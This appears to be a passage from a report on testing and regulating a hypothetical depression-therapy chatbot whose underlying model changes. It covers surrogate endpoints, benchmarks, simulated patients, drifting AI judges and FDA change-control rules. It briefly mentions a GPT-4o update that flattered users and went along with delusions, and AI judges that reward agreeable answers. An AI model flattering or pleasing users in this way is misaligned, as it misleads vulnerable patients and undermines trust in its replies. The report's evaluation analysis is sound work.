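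Most of the favourable evidence also concerns general-purpose models in emergencies. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult prompts without its surrounding safeguards or any health chatbot's instructions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave as part of Tern, or of whether it would let a distressed user finish an exercise.

How much uncertainty a maker accepts should depend on why it is changing the model. If the old model goes along with delusions and repeated tests show that the new one does not, patients may be better off with the new model even if no one has yet measured its effect on depression. If the new model's only advantage is that it is cheaper, patients take on an unknown risk with no expected gain in safety.

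A maker can limit the damage from a wrong decision by moving a small share of users first and having staff read flagged conversations, monitoring that the law may require anyway. This works best while the supplier still offers the old model, so that the maker can go back to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. However, a small first group will reveal only fairly common failures. If 1,000 people use the new version without a serious event, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

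## Whether tests without patients can replace a new trial

A chatbot's maker can run a new model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, within hours of getting it. The maker can also have the model talk with simulated patients and ask clinicians to rate its replies. A trial of the new version would take months. The quick tests could replace the trial if their scores predicted how much patients improve. A measurement used in place of the outcome is called a surrogate, and medical statisticians have long studied when to rely on one.

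### What a valid surrogate needs

Medicine uses surrogates to get answers sooner, and some have been misleading. *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026) mentions the cancer drug bevacizumab. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for breast cancer because patients taking it went longer before their disease got worse. Later trials did not show that patients taking it lived longer overall, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011.

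The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal criteria for surrogates in 1989. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The most demanding criterion is that, among people with the same surrogate measurement, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received (*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, 2025). If Tern's maker used the warmth of conversations as a surrogate, users with equally warm conversations would have to improve equally with the old and new versions. The mediator calculation relies on the same assumption.

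If this criterion fails, a new version can improve the surrogate and make patients worse off, even though patients with better surrogate scores do better. This is the surrogate paradox. Suppose Tern's old and new versions have these results:

| Version | Users with warm conversations | Their PHQ-9 improvement | Other users' improvement | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 7 | 5 | 6 |
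| New | 80% | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

With either version, people who have warm conversations improve by two points more than people who don't. The new version produces more warm conversations, so the maker would expect an average improvement of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 points. But the new model also lets people skip their exercises, which lowers everyone's improvement by 1.5 points, however warm the conversation. The average improvement is therefore 5.1 points. People on the waiting list improve by 3 points, so Tern's benefit falls from 3 points to 2.1.

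The paradox can also occur if the surrogate improves in people who benefit little and worsens in people who benefit more. Suppose an update gets 30 of every 100 users to start doing exercises, and they gain one point each. Another 20 stop and lose five points each. Ten more users per 100 now do the exercises, but average improvement falls by 0.7 points.

Heart patients have died because doctors relied on a misleading surrogate. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. A randomised trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

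### Too few versions with patient outcomes

Warmth can vary from one user to the next, but a benchmark gives a single score to the whole version. If the old version scores 80 and the new one 90, researchers running a trial of the two can't compare users of different versions who have the same score, so they can't check Prentice's last criterion. Instead, they need many comparisons between versions to see how well differences in benchmark scores predict differences in patients' outcomes.

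Even a benchmark that passed this check might not detect small improvements. Suppose each extra benchmark point goes with 0.1 points more benefit on the PHQ-9, but predictions for a new version are often wrong by up to a full PHQ-9 point. A new version would have to score more than ten points higher on the benchmark before its maker could be fairly confident it was better for patients. Statisticians call this minimum difference the surrogate threshold effect.

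A handful of comparisons would not be enough to show that benchmark differences predict outcome differences. If the correlation between the two were 0.8 across five comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.99, which includes zero. With the same correlation across 20 comparisons, it would run from about 0.55 to 0.92.

The trials described earlier include only two randomised comparisons between generative versions that measured symptoms. One gave Afghan women GPT-4 with or without supportive instructions, and the other compared ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT. None of the trials measured symptoms in patients given the same chatbot with two different underlying models. There therefore appear to be no usable comparisons for a change of model, which is the change suppliers impose most often.

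Trials of single versions could provide indirect evidence. The larger meta-analysis of generative chatbots covered 20 randomised trials, so in principle researchers could compare each chatbot's benefit with its benchmark score. However, the trials had different participants and control groups, which would also affect the benefit. Researchers would also have to run the benchmark on the versions tested, but suppliers have withdrawn some of those models, and some trials did not identify their model precisely.

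### What happened when people used the models

Bean and colleagues, who ran the British trial with invented medical cases, have most directly tested whether quick measurements predict human results. Between August and October 2024, each of the 1,298 participants worked on up to two of ten cases, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, from self-care to an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

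When the researchers gave the models the full cases, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, most of whom searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge, had 1.76 times these participants' odds of naming a relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
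|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions listed per participant response (95% interval for the average) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

A different model comes first in each row. Llama 3 did best when tested alone, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users listed one most often. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a company that chose the model that did best when tested alone could not have been sure that its users would do best.

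The transcripts show some of the reasons. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

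The researchers then checked whether two kinds of quick test could have predicted the participants' results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their cases and found that the models' accuracy on them was largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching case correctly.

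For the second test, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 simulated conversations. These simulated users chose the right level of care 57% of the time, compared with 43% for the human participants, and named a relevant condition 61% of the time. They were also much less varied than the humans. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. When simulated users did ten percentage points better on one case than on another, real people did only two to three points better. The simulated results for naming conditions had no relation to the human ones.

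These comparisons show how well the tests predicted which cases people would find hard. A chatbot maker needs to know which version will serve people better, and three models are too few to show whether the tests can predict that. A test that predicts hard cases poorly could still help identify the better version, though the table gives little reason to expect it.

### Newer models and simulated users

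The models in Bean's study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting information from people. In the audit of 50 patient questions, ChatGPT Health asked for more details in 91% of its replies. Such questions could help when first messages are incomplete, but people would still have to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. Nobody seems to have repeated the randomised study with current models.

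Other recent work supports part of the finding. *MTDiag* (2026) cites a review of 39 clinical benchmarks in which models scored up to 90% on knowledge questions but about 45% on diagnostic tasks closer to practice. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had models and trainee doctors question the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors got 48% right and the models 27%. Both results suggest that collecting information is harder for a model than answering exam questions. But neither result comes from real patients using a model, so they can't confirm how people use its answers.

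Trained users may get more from a model than the public does. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, though not clearly better than the AI alone. Studies with actual patients are only beginning. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation. No conversation met the study's criteria for a safety stop, but the physicians stepped in with corrections or additions in up to six. By the rule of three, up to 3% of such conversations could require a stop. The study also had no comparison group.

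Outside medicine, simulated users also differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 AI models playing customers with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, and they often rated the service more generously. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies in which simulated users were too predictable and cooperative.

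A person with depression may reply to a therapy chatbot in one word, avoid the subject or stop opening the app. A simulated patient who always answers can't show whether a new version of Tern loses more users in the third week than the old one.

Researchers can check simulated patients against records of real conversations, but suitable records are scarce. *PSI-Bench* (2026) assembled 1,398 human conversations to judge simulations of depressed patients, and 923 of them were chats in which paid online workers sought support. Those chats may be a poor guide to how patients with severe depression talk.

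### Mental-health test suites

By 2026 several groups had built tests specifically for mental-health conversations. Three of them show the range of methods.

| Test suite | What it scores | How it produces a score | What researchers compared the scores with |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Responses to possible suicide risk | AI judge grades simulated conversations | Clinicians' ratings of 90 conversations |
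| K-Bench | Responses to suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, plus general conduct | AI judge grades simulated conversations | Clinicians' ratings of 151 conversations |
| MindBench.ai | Clinical judgement, along with privacy, technical features and conversational style | Model rates possible replies to a client | Experts' ratings of the same replies |

VERA-MH comes from Spring Health, a mental-health company. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes its five-part scoring guide, which includes whether the chatbot notices a possible risk, asks about it directly and guides the user to human care. The chatbot's worst behavior in each part determines its rating for that part, so safe replies can't offset a dangerous one.

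To check the guide, three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations between simulated users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between the AI judge and the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81. The AI judge can therefore apply this guide about as consistently as clinicians do. The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating the test as a comprehensive certification.

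*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 125 configurations of 33 models, each in conversations of up to 20 turns with the same 200 simulated patients. The models differed most in how well they explored a risk, for example by asking about its urgency and what might protect the person. Scores for this ranged from 22 to 93 out of 100, while scores for basic clinical judgement averaged 99.8. An overall average would hide much of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for instance, ranked 91st overall but 41st on handling risk.

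Instructing a model to act as a therapist helped mainly the weaker models, and not uniformly. A model's public ranking may therefore not apply to the configuration a chatbot's maker uses, so the maker needs to test that configuration.

K-Bench's GPT-4o judge exactly matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician. A consensus cancels out some individual errors, so a single clinician would probably also agree with it more often than with a colleague. Clinicians agreed only 66% of the time on how severe a suicide risk was.

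Vowels and colleagues found that the simulated patients' messages resembled those of real users, but the real conversations came from studies that excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore covered only simulated patients who were not at risk, although the benchmark is mostly about patients who are.

MindBench.ai, a platform developed with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US patient organisation, has models rate replies to suicidal clients (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025, *Mindbench.ai*). The items come from an existing test of how well people recognise good responses, and a model does well if its ratings are close to those of experts. In one item, a client says their thoughts are too terrible to tell anybody. Experts gave −2.14 to a reply that stressed the helper's professional training, and +2.14 to one that reflected the client's fear of shocking people. But recognising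 a good reply is easier than writing one, and much easier than writing good replies for eight weeks.

Dwyer and colleagues also criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's general health benchmark, because few of its cases concern mental health and most of the clinicians who scored them work in other fields. Choosing the right experts makes a test more relevant, but it doesn't show whether the scores predict recovery. The checks on these three suites compare scores with professional opinion, and none measures whether users of higher-scoring versions recover more often or come to less harm.

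A test's scores would also have to predict patient outcomes better than a maker could from what it already knows, such as the model's price. K-Bench's risk scores tend to rise with price, so if more expensive models also helped patients more, the scores would correlate with recovery even if they predicted it no better than price does. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) applies this standard to scores for AI agents, counting a score as useful only if it improves on predictions from cost and other available information.

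Another weakness of public tests is that developers can train their models on the questions. Flathers and colleagues note that exam questions leak into training data. VERA-MH publishes its materials so that anyone can repeat the test, while K-Bench keeps its patient instructions and scoring examples private. A private test is harder to train for, but outsiders have to trust the people who run it.

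### When the grader changes

Most of these tests rely on an AI judge, which has its own underlying model. Sunkavalli's audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), measured the effect of changing that model. Twelve models each graded 977 essays by Brazilian students three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions from the same company.

| Change of grader | Change in the average score for the same essays |
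|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' scores would have fallen by 133 points even though their writing was the same. Grading each essay several times would not have prevented this, because repeated grading makes a score more stable but doesn't correct a grader that is too harsh.

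Checking the graders' correlation with human scores would not have revealed the problem either. All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the graders' average scores differed by up to 219 points. Correlation measures whether a grader puts essays in the right order, and a harsh grader can do that as well as a lenient one.

Tern's maker could have the same problem if it grades the old version with last year's judge and the new version with this year's. If it saved the old version's conversations, it can grade both sets with the same judge. If it has only the old scores, it needs examples that humans have already rated to calibrate the two judges. In Sunkavalli's tests, calibrating each grader on 100 human-rated essays removed almost all of the 133-point shift on average. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions of a grader was usually enough to detect four of the five changes,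 but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

AI judges of health conversations may be more stable than essay graders. Bentley and colleagues got similar ratings from four different judge models, perhaps because their guide covers specific behaviours. But in the study of exposure therapy, AI judges disagreed widely when they scored "therapeutic appropriateness", a broader quality. K-Bench always uses the same version of GPT-4o as its judge, which avoids the problem only as long as OpenAI keeps offering that version.

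A stable judge can still favour the wrong answers. Gorijavolu and colleagues warn that a judge trained to favour polished, agreeable answers may reward the same fault in the chatbot it grades. Such a judge might have given the flattering GPT-4o update high scores.

A test's format can also affect its results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six current models the same medical cases in several formats. Overall accuracy ranged from 79% to 84%, but on four emergency cases the share of answers recommending too little care ranged from 17% to 50%. A maker who rewrites the test between versions of a chatbot could mistake the effect of the new format for a change in safety.

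### Ruling out a bad version

The best argument for these tests is that they can reveal dangerous responses, even if they can't predict recovery. If a new version gives a simulated user instructions for suicide, its maker should reject it without waiting to see what happens to patients. Testers can also simulate far more emergencies than would occur in a trial. If a version handled 3,000 simulated crises without a serious failure, its failure rate in conversations like those would probably be below 1 in 1,000.

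A chatbot's failure with cooperative simulated patients is more informative than a pass. These patients give the chatbot more help than real people do, so a version that fails with them will often fail with real people too, though not always. Bean's figures imply that simulated users never chose the right level of care in ten to twelve of the 30 combinations of model and case, and the overall trend suggests that real participants chose correctly about a quarter of the time in such combinations. Testers should therefore read the failed conversations before rejecting a version.

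How much passing a test lowers the risk that an update is bad depends on whether the test can detect the fault that matters. Suppose 20 of every 100 updates would make Tern worse for its users, and a test fails 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 good ones. Of the 76 updates that pass, four are bad, so the risk falls from 20% to about 5%. Now suppose the bad updates make Tern worse by leading people to do fewer exercises, which the test doesn't measure. The test then fails bad updates no more often than good ones, say 2 of the 20 and 8 of the 80. Of the 90 that pass, 18 are bad, so the risk is still 20%.

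McKinney and colleagues describe a hierarchy of evidence that puts a silent trial between benchmarks and a randomised comparison with ordinary care. In a silent trial, the new version would receive real patients' messages, but the patients would see only the old version's replies. The trial would use real patients' words instead of a simulated patient's, but, like a rerun of old conversations, it would still test only one reply at a time.

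Another option is to test the new version with volunteers and invented cases. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release. Their own study took only eight weeks to collect its data and paid participants only £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Such a study could show whether people understand a new version's advice about when to seek care. To learn whether the new version relieves depression, the maker would still need people who have depression and enough time for them to get better.

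## How regulators treat products that change after their trials

Medicines change after their trials too. A factory replaces its equipment, a patent expires and other companies start making copies, or a virus mutates and last year's vaccine no longer matches it. Regulators seldom ask for a new trial after such changes. The evidence they accept instead depends on how well they understand why the product works.

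### Generic drugs, biological medicines and flu vaccines

A company that copies a drug does not have to show again that the drug helps patients. It makes a product with the same active ingredient in the same dose, gives both products to a few dozen volunteers at different times, and measures the drug in their blood. For most drugs, the FDA accepts the copy as bioequivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average levels lies between 80% and 125%, so an interval from 78% to 104% would fail. The blood test can replace a trial because the drug reaches the illness through the blood, so the same molecule at the same concentration should have the same effect. Nobody has found a measurement that captures nearly all of a chatbot's effect, as blood concentration does for a tablet.

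Biological medicines, such as antibodies grown in living cells, are too complex to reproduce exactly, and a new purification step can alter them. An international guideline from 2004, ICH Q5E, lets the manufacturer compare the product's structure, purity and potency before and after a change. The two versions must be highly similar but need not be identical, and the manufacturer must know enough about the product to predict that the remaining differences won't harm patients. If laboratory tests leave doubt, the manufacturer runs a bridging study, a small study that links the changed product to the original trials. Harmful changes can still go undetected. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anaemia drug, replaced one of its stabilising ingredients, and over the next few years a rare and serious immune reaction became much more common among patients. A chatbot's maker can compare replies before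 and after a change, but doesn't know which differences affect recovery. ICH Q5E also assumes that one manufacturer controls the process and can examine both products, whereas a chatbot's maker usually rents the model from a supplier.

Flu vaccines are the closest example of a regulated product with a replaceable part. Most years the World Health Organization recommends new strains, and manufacturers put them through a production process that regulators have already approved. The United States does not require a new efficacy trial for this, and the European Union stopped requiring small yearly antibody trials about a decade ago. Even so, US government estimates of how much vaccination reduced flu illness range from 10% in the 2004–05 season to 60% in 2010–11. Researchers make these estimates by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated patients every winter. A chatbot can similarly keep a fixed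 set of exercises while its model is replaced, but the model writes every reply, so replacing it changes far more than a new flu strain does. There is also no yearly measurement of how well chatbots work.

### When changed software needs a new authorisation

The FDA clears most moderate-risk devices through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process instead. After a device receives 510(k) clearance, its maker must submit a new 510(k) before making a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

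The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes turns this rule into a series of questions. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the software to its cleared specification, generally needs no submission. A change needs one if it creates a new risk of significant harm, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect how well the device performs clinically. The maker answers these questions itself and, if it decides that no submission is needed, records its reasons in its own files.

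If Tern were cleared for treating depression, correcting a button that failed to open an exercise would need only a note in the files. Replacing the underlying model would probably need a new submission, because the new model would write everything the patient reads. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time a maker takes to answer its questions. Those 90 days alone would use up the three months' notice that OpenAI and Mistral gave in the cases Facchini checked. A silent update would be even harder to fit within the rule, because Tern's maker could not have asked the rule's questions about the change beforehand.

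A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker get FDA authorization for some changes in advance. The FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote the plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued its guidance on plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024, according to Coleman's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025).

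The maker submits the plan with the device. One part describes the intended changes. Another sets out how the maker will test each change, which results count as a pass, and how it will release the update and inform users. A third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. The FDA reviews the plan and may ask the maker to narrow it. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make a listed change without returning to the agency, provided it follows the plan and the new version passes the tests. The maker records the results and updates the labelling.

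Tern's plan might allow a switch to a later model from the same supplier, with the exercises and intended use unchanged. The protocol might require a set of simulated crises, clinicians' ratings of 200 conversations, and a check on how many of the first 300 users finish their exercises. If the new model passed all three, the maker could switch to it. If it failed any of them, the maker would have to improve it, keep the old model or apply to the FDA for a new authorisation.

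This works well for software whose maker controls every part. But Tern's maker can't keep the old model after the supplier shuts it down, so if the new model fails a test a month before the shutdown, the maker could have no authorised version to offer. The plan also has to describe changes specifically enough for the FDA to judge how to test them, and nobody writing a plan today can describe in much detail a model that a supplier will release in 2028. The FDA would also be approving the tests before anyone knows whether passing them predicts recovery.

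### reSET and its predecessor

reSET, the addiction app mentioned earlier, is a digital therapy that people use on their phones alongside outpatient treatment. When the FDA authorised it in September 2017, it cited a 12-week trial in which 399 patients received either standard treatment or standard treatment plus a desktop version of the program. Abstinence was 40.3% with the program and 17.6% without it. The evidence of benefit therefore came from people who had used a computer in a clinic or at home, and the FDA carried it over to a phone.

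The FDA could do this with some confidence because both versions delivered written lessons from the same course, and a reviewer could compare them. It was riskier to assume that the trial result would hold without prizes. Patients in the trial could win them for completing modules and for drug-free urine tests, and they may have accounted for part of the difference. A clinic that prescribed reSET without prizes would have been offering a different treatment with the same software.

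For a generative chatbot, the precedent supports moving the same model from a website to a phone app, but it gives little support for replacing the model, because no reviewer can read every reply the two models might produce.

### The advisory committee's depression chatbot

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical product much like Tern. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a therapy device built on a large language model, which doctors would prescribe to adults aged 22 and over who had major depression and were not in therapy. The example patient had repeatedly refused to see a therapist but was willing to try software.

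FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the committee felt a waiting list might not be an ideal control. Members wanted trials to have few exclusions, to measure outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as everyday functioning, and to count how often the device missed signs of danger. They also wanted testing to begin under clinicians' supervision. Having few exclusions would make reweighting possible for more kinds of patient.

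The FDA then asked what should happen if the maker offered the device to more people. In successive versions of the example, people with a diagnosis could buy it without a prescription, people without a diagnosis could use it to diagnose and treat themselves, and the device could handle several conditions related to sadness. The FDA asked separately about extending it to people aged 21 and under.

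| Proposed extension | What committee members wanted |
|---|---|
| Sale without prescription to people with diagnosed depression | Mild cases only; results equivalent to supervised use; long-term safety data |
| Diagnosis and treatment with no clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or hand over when risk is high |
| Several conditions | The strongest evidence of the three, with long-term research and close monitoring |
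| Children and adolescents | Large trials in young people, run with specialists; separate design for each age group |

The committee did not consider a trial in supervised adults sufficient for any of these groups. It asked for evidence that an unsupervised device does as well as a supervised one, which is close to the comparison that REEACT and the internet-therapy trials suggest is needed.

Participants kept raising the subject of changes to the underlying model, though none of the FDA's questions directly covered what a maker should do about them. Committee member Goodman asked how often makers should revalidate a system that changes continuously. Miguel Amador of Complear Health replied that independent bodies should share in the monitoring, but the minutes record no interval. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that keep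 changing, especially with the FDA's limited staff. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine possible drift before authorisation rather than after.

Jacobson, who leads the Therabot team, argued that models develop so quickly that developers must do the testing themselves, with the FDA auditing their methods. This would be practical, but it would leave the choice of tests largely to companies that want to release the update. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, accepted that models would evolve but said that any new therapeutic strategy that emerged needed a separate trial. This rule would be useful for model changes, but the maker would have to notice that a new model was using a different strategy, which is difficult with a chatbot that chooses its own techniques.

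Several members also thought the label should give information about the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which the product is built. Patients and prescribers could then at least see when the model had been replaced.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

Nine months later, the FDA published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and is not intended to change policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Covington notes that the FDA's work on AI devices began with a similar paper in 2019, and that key guidance followed years later.

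Under the FDA's discussion paper, makers would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis describes what the software does, from giving general information, through directing someone to act, to acting under supervision or alone, and the other describes how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by the consultancy Innolitics, gives the examples of suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy, which is low on the grid, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital, which is high. Adding "talk to your doctor" to directive advice doesn't lower its position. Functions for patients may rank higher because patients can't easily check the answer.

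A new model could change a chatbot's position on this grid even if its label stayed the same. If Tern's old model explained several ways to cope with insomnia, and the new one told users to stop taking a sleeping pill, the product would be more directive and its errors would have more serious consequences. The maker would therefore need to reassess the product's grid position after changing the model, as well as repeat its tests. But Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each position would require, or how the grid relates to the existing classes of medical device.

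The maker would first test the whole product as patients would use it, which the paper calls benchmarking. The foundation model's own test results would not be enough. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the maker would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk.

| Element | Examples of what testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Time taken to escalate; sending too few or too many people to urgent care |
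| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation; drift over a long conversation; refusing too much |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence; deferring to a clinician |
| Clinical knowledge and tasks | Current guidelines; drug interactions |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling too early on one explanation |
| Measurement and calculation | Doses; implausible values |
| Communication | Plain language; empathy; coercive wording |
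| Reliability | Repeated runs; rephrased questions; long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Dialect, literacy and demographic differences |
| Acting as an agent | Errors in using other software; human approval before irreversible steps |

The list covers many of the faults described earlier, including the differences between repeated runs. It does not cover whether people keep using the product, complete their treatment or recover. Evidence on some of these outcomes would have to come from the next stage, which the paper calls clinical confirmation.

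The paper describes five forms of confirmation, in rising order of rigour:

1. Running the device on patients' past messages or records.
2. Running it silently alongside real care.
3. Having trained actors play patients.
4. Asking clinicians to judge its performance on real cases.
5. Conducting a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Hall Render says the FDA does not suggest a prospective trial for every device. Giese (2026) argues in *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article from the same consultancy as the account above, that the first two forms don't work for interactive devices. In therapy, they could test only one reply at a time, so only the prospective study could measure recovery with a depression chatbot.

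After authorisation, the results of a device's first tests would become a baseline. The paper suggests re-benchmarking a changed device, which means repeating the tests it passed before. Monitoring could include regular re-benchmarking even if nobody knows of a change, clinicians' review of a sample of real conversations, and checks for drift. Regular testing might help a maker catch a silent update, but it would not measure any loss of benefit.

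Two of the paper's 26 questions deal directly with changes. Question 22 asks which changes a maker could handle within its own quality system, the procedures it must follow when designing and checking its devices. Arnold & Porter describes options ranging from a record in the maker's files to FDA authorisation before the change, with a PCCP in between. Question 24 asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes made by a foundation model's supplier. The suggestions include technical controls and contracts with suppliers. A contract could require notice of every change, but the supplier contracts that Facchini read didn't guarantee a stable model, and a small chatbot company has little power to negotiate better terms.

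The paper also proposes a voluntary master file for each foundation model. The supplier would give the FDA confidential information, such as the model's structure, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and a commitment to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, chatbot makers could refer to the file without seeing its contents. According to the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. The files could partly solve the problem of silent updates, but only if suppliers took part. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose this information and asks what would make the files useful.

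### Responses to the paper

The FDA is considering whether "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Of the FDA's ideas, this is the most likely to affect future trials. Innolitics strongly supports the exchange, arguing that a premarket study tests one model version months before launch, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. It has also proposed rerunning a test every night to detect a supplier's unannounced changes.

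A nightly test would be cheap and probably reveal large changes in a chatbot's answers. But monitoring without a control group has the same weakness as the insurer's data on Tern, because depressed people often improve anyway. If a new model halved Tern's three-point benefit, users' average improvement would fall from 6 points to 4.5, and the maker would have to work out whether the model or a change in who was signing up had caused the drop. The argument is stronger for faults that anyone can recognise in a transcript than for lost benefit. Innolitics also sells regulatory services to companies that would gain from lighter premarket requirements.

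The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. The commenters included patients, care providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the grid in principle but asks for clear criteria in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It warns against sharp boundaries because makers might design products to fall just below one. It also opposes presuming that products for patients carry more risk.

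The Chamber would replace a general assessment of "competency" with tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform, including how it responds as new information emerges. A maker can repeat those tests when it changes the model. A general finding of competence is harder to carry over to a new model because it is unclear which abilities it depended on. But task tests would miss a fault in any task nobody had listed, as happened with the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users.

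### What is authorised, and what the pilot permits

GAO reported that the FDA had not authorised any mental-health chatbot by November 2026. In a briefing a year earlier, the FDA said it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices that did not use AI. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page from an app company, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's September list and found no generative product for a mental-health condition.

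In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product in another field that uses a language model to talk with patients. According to Innolitics, a fixed protocol determines its clinical decisions. A new model in such a product could still misinterpret what a patient says, but it couldn't introduce a treatment outside the protocol.

Companies can also offer an unauthorised device through TEMPO, a pilot the FDA runs together with a new Medicare payment scheme. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale and some rules on research with patients. The device must support outpatient care supervised by clinicians and must not present a potential for serious risk. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US-based manufacturers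 in each of four clinical areas. These manufacturers must collect data on patients' results and are expected to apply for authorisation later. Patients must also give enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. Outside the payment scheme, the ordinary rules still apply.

Limbic, one of the participants in the FDA pilot, uses generative AI to deliver therapy. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that its product, Unpacked, gives Medicare patients 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Giese adds that licensed clinicians review the sessions and receive safety alerts, and that the service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders.

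FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. Giese goes further, inferring from Limbic's selection that the FDA considered the clinical evidence sufficient to put Unpacked on the market. Patients can take selection to mean that the FDA has accepted a supervised experiment, but not that the therapy works.

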